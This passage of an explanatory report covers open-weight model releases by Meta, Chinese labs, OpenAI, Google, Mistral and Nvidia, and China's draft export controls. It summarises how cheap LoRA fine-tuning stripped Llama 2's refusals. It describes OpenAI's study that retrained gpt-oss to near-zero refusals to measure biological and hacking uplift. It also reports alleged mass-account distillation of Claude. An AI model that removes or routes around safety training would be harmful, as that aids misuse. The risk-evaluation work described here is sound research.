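The July letter separates unintentional harm, such as a model giving bad medical advice, from deliberate misuse. Zuckerberg thought open models would cause less unintentional harm because more people could inspect them. Outsiders can test weights more thoroughly than a service behind an API, but Meta could not make users install a fix.

On misuse, he argued that Llama added little to what people could already find with a search engine, and that large institutions with more computing power could keep small-scale criminals in check. Meta had tested the first claim by having pairs of volunteers plan a fictitious chemical or biological attack, some with the internet alone and others with Llama 3.1 as well. It found no significant gain from the model. The result supports the release of that model, but it does not show what people might do with the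 same weights later, with better tools and further training.

Meta's refusal training offered little protection against anyone who meant harm. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish used LoRA to fine-tune the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on one graphics processor for less than $200. The fine-tuned model refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two tests. So the safety of a release depended almost entirely on how much harm the model could do without safeguards.

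Zuckerberg also thought that closing models would not keep them from China, because its spies were skilled and a model's weights would fit on a portable drive. He argued that the United States would do better to build a strong open ecosystem and have its leading companies work closely with the government. If theft is that easy, secrecy only delays China's access. But a delay of a few months may matter, and the risk of theft is also an argument for better security.

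In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes of the People's Liberation Army, had adapted an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta replied that the use was unauthorised and broke its acceptable-use policy, and that one outdated American model was irrelevant beside China's own spending on AI. Days later Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors, whom the same policy had barred from using it for military purposes. The Chinese project was small, with about 100,000 military dialogue records for training, so it is weak evidence that Llama helped China much, but it does show that the policy could not stop a user who ignored it.

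## Chinese developers: opening their models, then holding some back

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a model that outscored Meta's best model in DeepSeek's own tests. Less than two months earlier, news had come out that Chinese military researchers had adapted an old version of Meta's Llama. By mid-2026, Chinese companies were making the strongest open-weight models. A few months later, some of them began to hold back weights or abilities, and the Chinese government proposed export controls that would cover their largest models.

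### DeepSeek V3 and R1

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 and funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. DeepSeek released V3, a mixture-of-experts model, in December 2024. Much of each layer in V3 consists of many small networks, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so it takes much less computation to train and run than an ordinary model of its size. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes this design, the training method and the engineering that made efficient use of the company's chips. DeepSeek released the weights under its own licence, which allowed commercial use but prohibited certain uses.

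R1 followed on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which writes out its working at length before it answers. OpenAI's o1 already did this, but OpenAI hid most of the working from users, while DeepSeek showed it. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence and explicitly allowed people to train other models on its outputs, which OpenAI's terms forbid for competing models. It also published six smaller models, built on Qwen and Llama, that it had trained on R1's answers.

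*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how DeepSeek trained the model to reason. DeepSeek started with V3, before any instruction training, and gave it problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and coding. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and a program checked them. Training then made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. DeepSeek reported that this raised the model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%, without any human examples of reasoning to copy. The resulting model mixed languages and its output was hard to read, so DeepSeek added further stages to produce R1.

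These papers disclosed far more about method than OpenAI had for GPT-4, but DeepSeek withheld the training data and most of the training code. Within days, Hugging Face started a project called Open R1 to rebuild the missing parts.

### What the $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It said this covered only the official training run, not earlier research and trial experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the price of the chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, the cluster's 2,048 chips would have cost about $61 million. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had spent a total of about $1.6 billion on servers.

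Many people nevertheless compared the $5.6 million with the entire budgets of American laboratories. A fairer comparison is Meta's final run for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which took 11 times as many GPU-hours as V3's on similar chips. Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, also about 11 times as many as V3 uses, and both companies trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens. So V3 was cheap to train, and its design explains most of the saving. The reinforcement learning that taught R1 to reason added only $294,000, according to a later figure.

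According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), the cost claim moved markets more than the model's abilities did. Nvidia's shares fell 17% from the close of trading on 24 January to the close on 27 January, because investors concluded that AI might need fewer chips. DeepSeek also charged only $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview, and anyone with the hardware could offer R1 for less. But investors were probably wrong about chips. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, found that demand for them did not decline over the next eighteen months, while people used both open and closed models much more.

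### Qwen, GLM and Kimi

Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, released the first Qwen weights in August 2023. At first it required companies with more than 100 million monthly users to ask permission to use them, a lower threshold than Meta's. In 2025 it put the whole Qwen3 series under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but it kept its largest models of that year, called Max, closed and sold access to them through its cloud service.

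Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and makes the GLM models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes Kimi.

| Model | Weights published | Parameters (used per token) | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion (37 billion) | Custom licence; commercial use allowed |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 671 billion (37 billion) | MIT |
| Qwen3, largest open version | April 2025 | 235 billion (22 billion) | Apache 2.0 |
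| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion (32 billion) | MIT, but very large products must display the model's name |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 355 billion (32 billion) | MIT |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | Custom licence; large sellers of access need an agreement |

Moonshot's terms became stricter as its models improved. A company with a successful product built on K2 only had to display the model's name, but a large company that sells access to K3 needs Moonshot's agreement. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 but did not publish the weights until 26 July, so it was the only supplier for ten days.

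K3 was more expensive than R1. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 used more tokens than most models to do the same work. Taboga reported that running one standard set of tests cost $2,437 with K3, $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $712 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

Around K3's release, between 15 and 17 July, shares in Zhipu, whose GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model before K3, fell 35.1%. Those of MiniMax, another Chinese model developer, fell 17.1%, and Nvidia's fell 4.6%. Alibaba and Tencent, which also publish models but earn most of their money elsewhere, lost about 1%. Taboga took this as a sign that a strong open model does most harm to companies that sell little except models. The evidence is suggestive at best, because he did not try to separate K3's effect from those of company earnings, a wider fall in chip stocks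 and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran on the same days.

### Why they gave models away

Liang explained his reasons in July 2024, before DeepSeek was famous, in an interview with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr. He said that in a fast-changing technology a closed model gives only a temporary advantage, and that even OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. He thought DeepSeek's lasting strength was its staff and what they learned. He also thought the company lost nothing by publishing, and said engineers took pride in seeing others follow their work. He called open source more cultural than commercial. Liang could take this view more easily than most founders because High-Flyer funded DeepSeek, which did not yet depend on selling its models.

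After Kimi K2 came out in July 2025, a Moonshot engineer wrote a personal blog post giving more practical reasons for publishing the weights. The engineer wrote that openness helped the company's reputation, since a closed K2 would have attracted much less attention, and that outsiders had adapted K2 to other hardware within a day or so. Publishing the weights also forced Moonshot to make a good model, the engineer argued, because it could not hide a weak one behind a polished app.

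Robin Li, the chief executive of the search company Baidu, had long argued that closed models would stay ahead. In February 2025 he told investors that Baidu had learned from DeepSeek that opening its best models could greatly help adoption. This was probably a sincere change of mind, since he had seen DeepSeek become famous in a week.

Outside analysts have added reasons that the companies rarely give, including trust. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that Chinese companies gained trust abroad by publishing their weights, at the cost of revenue. Microsoft's behaviour supports this. It offered DeepSeek's R1 on its cloud within days of the model's release, but Brad Smith told the US Senate in May 2025 that Microsoft employees could not use DeepSeek's app, partly because the app sent data to China. Customers can avoid sending data to China by downloading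 the weights or using them through an American host.

The chip shortage is another likely reason Chinese developers open their models. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) noted that Chinese companies with limited access to advanced chips struggle to serve users while also training their next model. Open weights let other companies do some of the serving. Liang said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money, though he did not offer this as a reason for openness. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers for a time after launching K3 because it could not meet demand.

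Webster also thought that the attention DeepSeek received had shown other start-ups how to attract investors and recruits. In the days after K3, Moonshot was reportedly seeking a stock-market listing at a valuation of about $30 billion. Webster suggested a different benefit for Alibaba, that foreign developers who use Qwen might send more business to China's cloud companies. This would make Qwen a complement in Spolsky's sense.

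Price competition in China probably made it easier for developers to open their models. In May 2024 DeepSeek priced an earlier model so low that Alibaba, Baidu and others cut their own prices within weeks, some of them to zero. A company that earns almost nothing from access to a model loses little revenue by publishing it. The companies have not given this reason themselves; it is an inference from their situation.

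The Chinese state also encouraged openness, but it does not seem to have started it. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source and openness. Three days later an industry ministry official said that Chinese open models had passed 10 billion downloads (Global Times, *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion*, 2026). Webster pointed out that the phrase about open source dates from a 2017 government plan, before large language models existed, and that in the same speech Xi also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster concluded that the government had not yet decided how to balance the two aims.

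### The dispute over distillation

American companies say that Chinese laboratories caught up partly by training on the outputs of American models. This technique, called distillation, saves computing power because the stronger model has already done the search for good answers. DeepSeek's first reasoning model, which learned without human examples, wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems in each of 10,400 training steps. That is about 5.3 million answers, many of them wrong. A model trained by distillation can skip most of this work and learn from finished solutions.

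In the first version of its R1 paper, DeepSeek compared two ways of training a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model scored 47.0% on the mathematics competition after training by trial and error, and 72.6% after training on R1's answers. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to train its smaller models. A model trained on another model's answers still needs a good base model, which the developer must either pay to train or get from someone else.

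OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models. In the current version of the R1 paper, DeepSeek says it trained the base model for V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It says it did not include these answers intentionally. This is plausible, since ChatGPT's text was common on the web by 2024, but the explanation would not apply to an accusation about later models.

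In February 2026, Anthropic made a much more specific accusation, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it does not sell in China. It used internet addresses, request data and information from other companies to attribute over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and Moonshot had concentrated on coding and tool use. Anthropic later accused Alibaba as well.

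If the numbers are right, the exchanges matter much more for some companies than for others. DeepSeek's 150,000 are less than a fifth of the number of R1-generated examples it used to train its small models. They might have improved a few skills, but they cannot explain how DeepSeek built V3 or R1, which were a year old by then. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges are over four times the number of those training examples, and MiniMax's 13 million about sixteen times. Either would be enough to shape a model's behaviour considerably.

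Anthropic published its totals and a description of its methods, but not the request logs, so outsiders cannot check who was behind the accounts. It has an obvious interest in the matter, because it competes with these companies and has lobbied for tighter controls on chip exports to China. But only Anthropic could see the traffic, and releasing the logs would expose users and help others evade detection. Its claim that the accounts broke its terms is stronger than any claim of theft, because copyright law gives weak protection to machine-written text. Anthropic itself agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had taken from pirate sites.

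In July 2026, US officials spoke of investigating distillation and possibly imposing sanctions. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) replied that the United States was politicising trade and technology and stigmatising Chinese companies on groundless pretexts.

### The draft export controls

Outsiders had speculated since R1 that China would restrict open models, and in July 2026 news outlets reported talks about tighter control. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. China has used this catalogue in a dispute with the United States before, adding algorithms in 2020 after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business.

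Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by an American law firm, explains that a company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

- The developer used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

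Core technology includes the weights, source code and architecture. The ranking test is very broad. ChinaTalk reports that it could apply to overall performance, specialised skills, safety, training efficiency or how often people call the model, and that the ministries named no ranking body. Separate rules in the draft would require a licence for models trained on data the state considers "important" and ban the export of models trained on "core" data. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) described the size test as applying only to models trained on important data, but the lawyers treat the size test and the data rules as separate.

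Whether a company needs a licence would depend on how it supplies the model, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The table combines this account with Akin's.

| How a company supplies a model that meets a test | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Foreign customers use it through an API, app or website | No licence |
| Customers run a lightweight version on their own devices | No licence |
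| The company runs it on its own servers abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
| A foreign company receives the weights and runs it | Licence |
| The company publishes the weights for everyone | Licence, possibly automatic |
| The weights are already public | Exempt |

Under the draft, the simplest way to sell a model abroad is therefore to keep it closed, although foreign customers distrust Chinese servers. Officials have tried to reassure developers about open releases. A commentary in the state-owned Global Times, *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), promised "immediate approval upon filing" for open-source releases. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told the South China Morning Post that it was unclear what this would mean in practice, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight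 ecosystem* (2026). He expected the paperwork to delay or prevent some deals with foreign cloud companies. Even if every approval is immediate, the government would know about each release in advance and could stop approving them.

The commerce ministry justified the draft by citing the risk that criminals or hostile groups would use AI to attack infrastructure, defence companies or government systems. ChinaTalk believes the draft is also meant to protect valuable intellectual property, which is plausible because the list covers chip designs and methods for running large computing clusters as well as dangerous tools.

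The draft had not become law by early December. Public consultation closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still calls it a proposal. But under one part, in force since 16 October, exporters must register with the commerce ministry before they export any technology on the list. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give licensing a model's weights to a foreign user as an example of such an export. It is less clear whether posting weights on a public website counts, because no contract is involved. ChinaTalk noticed that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant to capture such releases.

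### Applying the tests to Kimi K3

K3 almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. ChinaTalk, citing the research group Epoch AI, reports that no released Chinese model had reached that threshold by 20 October 2026 and that the largest had used about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of it.

Such a large model can stay below 10^26 operations because it uses only a small share of its parameters for each token. Engineers often estimate the operations in the main stage of training as six times the number of parameters used per token, times the number of training tokens. For DeepSeek V3 this gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24. K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so Moonshot would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26. If K3 used all 2.8 trillion parameters for every token, about six trillion tokens would have been enough. A compute test borrowed from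 American rules therefore misses most large Chinese models, which is presumably why the ministries added a test based on size.

K3 easily passes the size test. It would also have passed the ranking test at its release, when it came third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used combination of benchmarks. Passing either test is enough, so the draft covers K3. But Moonshot published the weights in July, and the exemption for public technology lets people abroad keep using and copying them. The exemption does not cover what Moonshot kept private, such as its training code and intermediate versions of the model, so Moonshot would need a licence to share those.

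K3.1 Pro, the successor Moonshot trained from K3, also has 2.8 trillion parameters and so meets the size test. *JFinBench* (2026), a set of Japanese finance exams, lists it as open-weight and scores it 3.5 points above K3. Its weights differ from K3's, so K3's release would not exempt it. Moonshot would need to have published K3.1 Pro before the new rules take effect, or rely on automatic approval. ChinaTalk expects other developers to hurry to release large models before the rules take effect.

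DeepSeek, Z.ai and Xiaomi had no model above two trillion parameters in October, but all had models near or above one trillion. A company could design its next model to stay just under the limit, though a good model might still rank in a top ten.

### Weights and skills held back

In November 2026 Alibaba released a new Qwen flagship without its weights. Bloomberg's Ding and Anderson presented this as part of a wider change after the export proposal. They also reported that Moonshot had reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and that Tencent had done the same with its Hy4 model before releasing it that month. Both companies tried to preserve or improve their models' defensive skills.

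The draft cannot be the whole explanation. Z.ai had already carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it opened GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the ministries published anything. Alibaba had a commercial reason to close its flagship and had kept its Max models closed in 2025. It still published smaller models in 2026, including a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.8 in August, according to *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). The compressed version of that model takes up about 29 gigabytes, so an enthusiast can run it on one powerful graphics card. It does little to reduce demand for the flagship on Alibaba's cloud.

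Removing dangerous skills is a compromise between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Leaving material on cyberattacks out of the training data gives users less to recover than training the model to refuse. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that this was a good but imperfect balance between cost and effectiveness. Someone with the weights can still fine-tune the model on the missing material, and a model that is good enough at finding flaws to help defenders will often help attackers too.

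Larger models will make full release harder to justify commercially, whatever the ministries decide. In September Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters. All would exceed the draft's size limit, and few outsiders could afford to run them even if they had the weights.

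## OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Nvidia: open models beside closed ones

Like Alibaba, OpenAI and Google publish smaller models and sell access to their largest ones. Mistral has alternated between open and closed flagship models. Nvidia publishes models mainly because it sells the chips that run them.

### OpenAI's return to open weights

Eleven days after DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, a Reddit user asked Sam Altman during a question-and-answer session whether OpenAI would release model weights. Altman replied that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that some of his colleagues disagreed and that changing the strategy was not OpenAI's highest priority.

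OpenAI announced at the end of March 2025 that it would publish a language model. In a statement that the programmer Willison (2025) posted on his blog, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said start-ups and developers wanted to fine-tune models, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data. In July OpenAI postponed the release indefinitely over safety concerns, according to Heise's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. It published two models, called gpt-oss, on 5 August.

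The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters, uses 5.1 billion of them for each token and runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. The smaller has 21 billion parameters and runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. Both carry the Apache 2.0 licence. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) reported that the larger model scored close to o4-mini on the main reasoning tests. OpenAI had been selling o4-mini, a small closed model, since April.

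OpenAI disclosed more about gpt-oss than it had about any of its main language models since GPT-3. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the architecture in detail and reports that the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips to train. At an assumed $2 an hour, that comes to $4.2 million, excluding research and staff costs. OpenAI described the training data only as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, and it withheld the training code. So gpt-oss does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

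Two days later OpenAI released GPT-5, a stronger model, without publishing its weights. It advised developers who wanted a model that handles images or has built-in tools to use the paid API. Goldman (2025) noted in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that the company was still keeping its most valuable intellectual property to itself. OpenAI probably lost few sales to gpt-oss, because many likely users, such as the telecoms company Orange, wanted a model they could run on their own machines. OpenAI also gave a political reason for releasing gpt-oss, saying that open models made in the United States would help spread "democratic AI rails". It did not name China, but Heise read the release as an answer to Chinese competition.

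### Testing the most dangerous version of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, its researchers used the company's best training methods to make the most dangerous versions of the model they could, and tested those versions (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They did this because earlier developers of open models had usually reported how often the released model refused harmful requests, which is a poor measure of risk when anyone can retrain the model.

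The team imagined an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Further training brought the model's refusals close to zero without harming its general abilities. The team then trained one version on biology and another on computer-security exercises.

They wanted to know whether either version would reach the "High" level in OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The team compared the retrained models with OpenAI's closed o3, which the company had judged to be below High, and with three Chinese open-weight models: the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

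| Test | Result for the retrained gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|
| Written questions about biological threats | Above the approximate expert score of 20%; level with the Chinese models |
| Practical laboratory knowledge | Within about a point of o3; below the experts' consensus answers (80%) |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Below o3 and below the median expert (42%) |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | Below o3 and the 80th-percentile expert (36.4%); above the Chinese models |
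| Professional-level hacking challenges | Three points below o3 |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without help | 0%, like every other model |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more biology tests. On average, the retrained models scored about as well as o3 and three to five points better than R1 with web browsing.

Retraining barely improved the model's hacking, because most of its failures were general, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them. So many attempts may be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but they would probably expose an attacker on a live system.

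They also found that limiting the training data had little effect. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology material in gpt-oss's training data, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. This does not show that leaving a subject out altogether would fail.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither retrained model reached High. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add a little to the biological capabilities of open models but would not greatly advance them. They had not retrained the Chinese models, so the comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss added. But they had little specialist data and used simple tools, and a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model. They warned that a series of releases, each slightly better than the last, could reach High without any one of them looking dangerous.

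### What the outside reviewers said

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review the method. They made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11. These included a new test of laboratory procedures that were not available online, so that a model could not have memorised the answers.

METR (2025) had made 17 of the 22 recommendations and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of its six most urgent ones. The sixth was to publish clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it decides holistically, and later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology. It did not share the thresholds or the reasoning behind them.

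OpenAI's o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests the company used for it. The exception was finding errors in published procedures. OpenAI's judgement that these models were below High therefore seems to have rested heavily on that one skill, and outsiders cannot tell what score would have stopped the release.

METR's review was also narrow. Its staff signed a nondisclosure agreement, OpenAI had to approve their post, and they removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request. They could recommend only steps that OpenAI could take within 14 working days. OpenAI did not ask them whether it should publish the weights, or what might happen if an actor with more money retrained the model. METR gave the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss for its own research and then publishes the result. This was a considerable gap in the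 review, because a permissive licence encourages such work.

OpenAI did at least state what kind of attacker it had in mind. Zhang (2026) argues in a Tsinghua University master's thesis, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, that developers routinely leave this vague, which makes their results hard to interpret or compare. Zhang also quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". For gpt-oss, the comparison with other open models is the stronger evidence, because people could already download models that were nearly as capable, whatever OpenAI's thresholds were.

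### No successor so far

By early November 2026, fifteen months after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had not published a general successor. In October 2025 it published gpt-oss-safeguard, two fine-tuned versions that sort text according to a written policy. OpenAI's website lists GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and several other closed models released from July 2026 onwards, but no new open-weight language model. Users of its developer forum were still asking for one in *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*.

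Cost is unlikely to be what stops OpenAI from releasing a stronger open model. The final training run for gpt-oss-120b cost perhaps 0.03% of the company's operating loss for the second quarter of 2026, which was $12.3 billion according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade*. A stronger model would cost more, but still little by OpenAI's standards.

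Risk and competition are more plausible reasons. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at the same pace, so a successor good enough to attract attention in 2026 would be harder to clear for release. It would also compete with the cheaper models that OpenAI now sells. OpenAI has not explained the gap, so this is a guess.

OpenAI also benefits from gpt-oss when comparing hardware. *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (August 2026) uses gpt-oss-120b to compare OpenAI's new chip with others. A public model suits this purpose because competitors can run it too.

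### Google's Gemma

Google has released open models more regularly, starting with the first Gemma models in February 2024 and adding a new generation roughly every year since. All of them are small beside its flagship Gemini models. The largest Gemma 3, from March 2025, has 27 billion parameters, and the largest Gemma 4, from April 2026, has 31 billion. Google does not disclose how large Gemini is, but it presumably has many times more parameters.

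Gemma's early terms allowed commercial use but could cause problems for companies. Google reserved the right to restrict use, and it counted any model trained on Gemma's outputs to behave like Gemma as a derivative. A company that used Gemma to write training data could therefore find its own model subject to Google's terms. By 2026, Qwen and gpt-oss had both been available under Apache 2.0 for months, which gave cautious lawyers a clear reason to prefer them. Google adopted the same licence for Gemma 4.

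Gemma trails Gemini in Google's own tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Gemma 3 scored 42%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, announced two weeks later, scored 84%. Part of the difference came from Gemini's long reasoning before it answered, which Gemma 3 did not do. Gemma 4 does reason this way and reached 84% a year after Gemini did, but by then Gemini 3 Pro had scored 92%. Small models usually fall further behind on long tasks than on exam questions, so this benchmark may not show the full gap.

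Google therefore gives away a model roughly comparable to last year's Gemini, in a size that suits laptops and phones. Developers who start with Gemma may later pay for Gemini or Google's cloud, and apps that run a model on the device make Android phones more useful. Google can keep releasing Gemma for a long time because search advertising pays for it, a small model costs little, and Gemma takes few customers from Gemini.

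### Mistral's changes of policy

Mistral has no such business behind it. Former researchers from Meta and DeepMind founded the company in Paris in 2023, and it became known for publishing its models' weights. It released Mistral 7B that September by posting a download link with almost no explanation, and Mixtral followed in December, both under the Apache 2.0 licence.

In February 2024 Mistral launched Mistral Large as a closed model, sold through its own API and Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft invested €15 million in the company. Some members of the European Parliament were angry because Mistral had lobbied for lighter rules in the EU's AI Act, partly by arguing that Europe needed its own open-source champions, while negotiating with Microsoft. Mistral replied that it would keep publishing other models.

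Mistral tried a compromise for a while. In July 2024 it published the weights of Mistral Large 2 for research only, and companies had to buy a licence to use the model commercially. It kept Mistral Medium 3 closed in May 2025. Then in December 2025 it published Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0. By November 2026 it had published the weights of Large 4 too.

Mistral has not fully explained why it returned to open models. Competition is a likely reason, since few customers would pay for a closed model when Chinese companies gave away one as good or better. European banks and governments also want models they can run themselves, without depending on American or Chinese suppliers. Mistral can charge them for installing and adapting a model even when the weights are free. It has also begun to build its own data centres, which give it another service to sell alongside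 an open model. Investors are covering the shortfall until these sales meet its costs. The most prominent is the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, which invested €1.3 billion in 2025.

### Nvidia's Nemotron

Nvidia has the simplest motive for releasing open models. It sells most of the chips that train and run AI models, so it gains when more people use models, whoever made them. In the year to January 2025, data-centre products brought in about $115 billion of its $130 billion revenue.

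Nvidia trained its first Nemotron models from scratch, and from late 2024 it also made several by training Meta's Llama further. Nemotron 3, which it began to release in December 2025, is Nvidia's own model. In March 2026 Nvidia announced a coalition with eight AI companies, including Mistral, Perplexity and the coding-tool maker Cursor, to develop open models together. Mistral and Nvidia were to train the first one on Nvidia's cloud and publish it as a basis for Nemotron 4.

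If a Nemotron model cost $500 million to develop, Nvidia would need about $667 million in extra sales to recover that, or 0.6% of its data-centre revenue, because it kept about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs in that year. A company that sells only access to models has no comparable way to recover the cost of one it gives away.

Nvidia also releases open models to protect its chip sales. Its largest customers include Google, Amazon and OpenAI, which all design their own chips. If they came to run most of the world's AI on those chips, Nvidia would lose sales. Open models help thousands of smaller companies run AI themselves, most of which will buy or rent Nvidia's hardware. Other chipmakers benefit too, because open models also run on their chips. OpenAI worked with AMD, Cerebras and Groq as well as Nvidia to prepare gpt-oss for launch.

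### What each company opens, and for how long

| Company | What it publishes | What it sells | Who pays for the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two models from 2025, close to its small closed model of the time | Subscriptions and API access to stronger models | Investors and paying customers |
| Google | Small models, about a year behind Gemini on one test | Advertising, cloud services, Gemini | Advertisers |
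| Mistral | Its largest models again since December 2025 | Hosting, installation and customisation | Investors and business customers |
| Nvidia | General models, with much of their training data | Chips | Chip buyers |

Nvidia is likely to keep releasing open models the longest, since a better Nemotron does not take sales from its important products. It could still lose interest if its chip sales fell or if large customers objected to the competition. Google will probably go on publishing small models, but it has given no sign that it would open Gemini. Mistral's policy is harder to predict because it has changed course twice in three years. It would be tempted to close its flagship again if it ever built one that customers could not match for free. OpenAI has made one major open release and has not followed it up.

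### Whether open models will do different work

Nathan Lambert, who surveyed the licences and motives of open developers in his Harvard lecture, thinks most companies are opening models for the wrong purpose. In *What comes next with open models*, an early 2026 essay in his newsletter Interconnects, he argued that they should stop chasing the closed frontier and build small models that do one to three tasks extremely well.

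Lambert put open models 6 to 18 months behind the best closed ones and expected the gap to grow. Distillation used to work well because a model could learn from another's complete answers, but coding agents now learn largely by practising in elaborate simulated environments, which a company can easily hide. Closed developers also design the model, its tools and its interface together, while an open model has to work with everyone's software. Lambert saw a better market for open models in the repetitive jobs inside larger tasks, such as summarising files. A small open model could do these jobs ten times faster than the closed model directing the work, and at a hundredth of the cost.

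The saving could be large. If a job costs $1 with a closed model and 80 cents of that goes on routine steps, moving those steps to a model a hundred times cheaper cuts the total to just under 21 cents. But the closed developer then earns 20 cents from the job instead of a dollar, and needs five times as many jobs to make up the loss. So the cheaper model, which Lambert calls a complement, also competes with the closed one, at least at first.

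Closed developers can respond by selling cheap models themselves. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol and Luna in September 2026 for customers who want different balances of ability and cost, and it can build such models into its own agents. These models will rarely be a hundred times cheaper than a flagship, and they do not help customers who must keep files on their own machines, but they will be convenient enough for many others.

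Lambert's forecast of a growing gap also looks less secure since Kimi K3 came third on a leading index in July 2026, although he had argued that public benchmarks miss much of what closed models do better. He is probably right that small specialised models would be useful, but it is less clear who will pay for them. Publicity is one of the main rewards for opening a model, as Moonshot's engineer admitted, and a model that does one dull task well attracts very little. The companies that need such models may have to train their own, starting from weights that Google, Nvidia or Alibaba has published.

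## Meta after Llama 4: a closed model, then open versions

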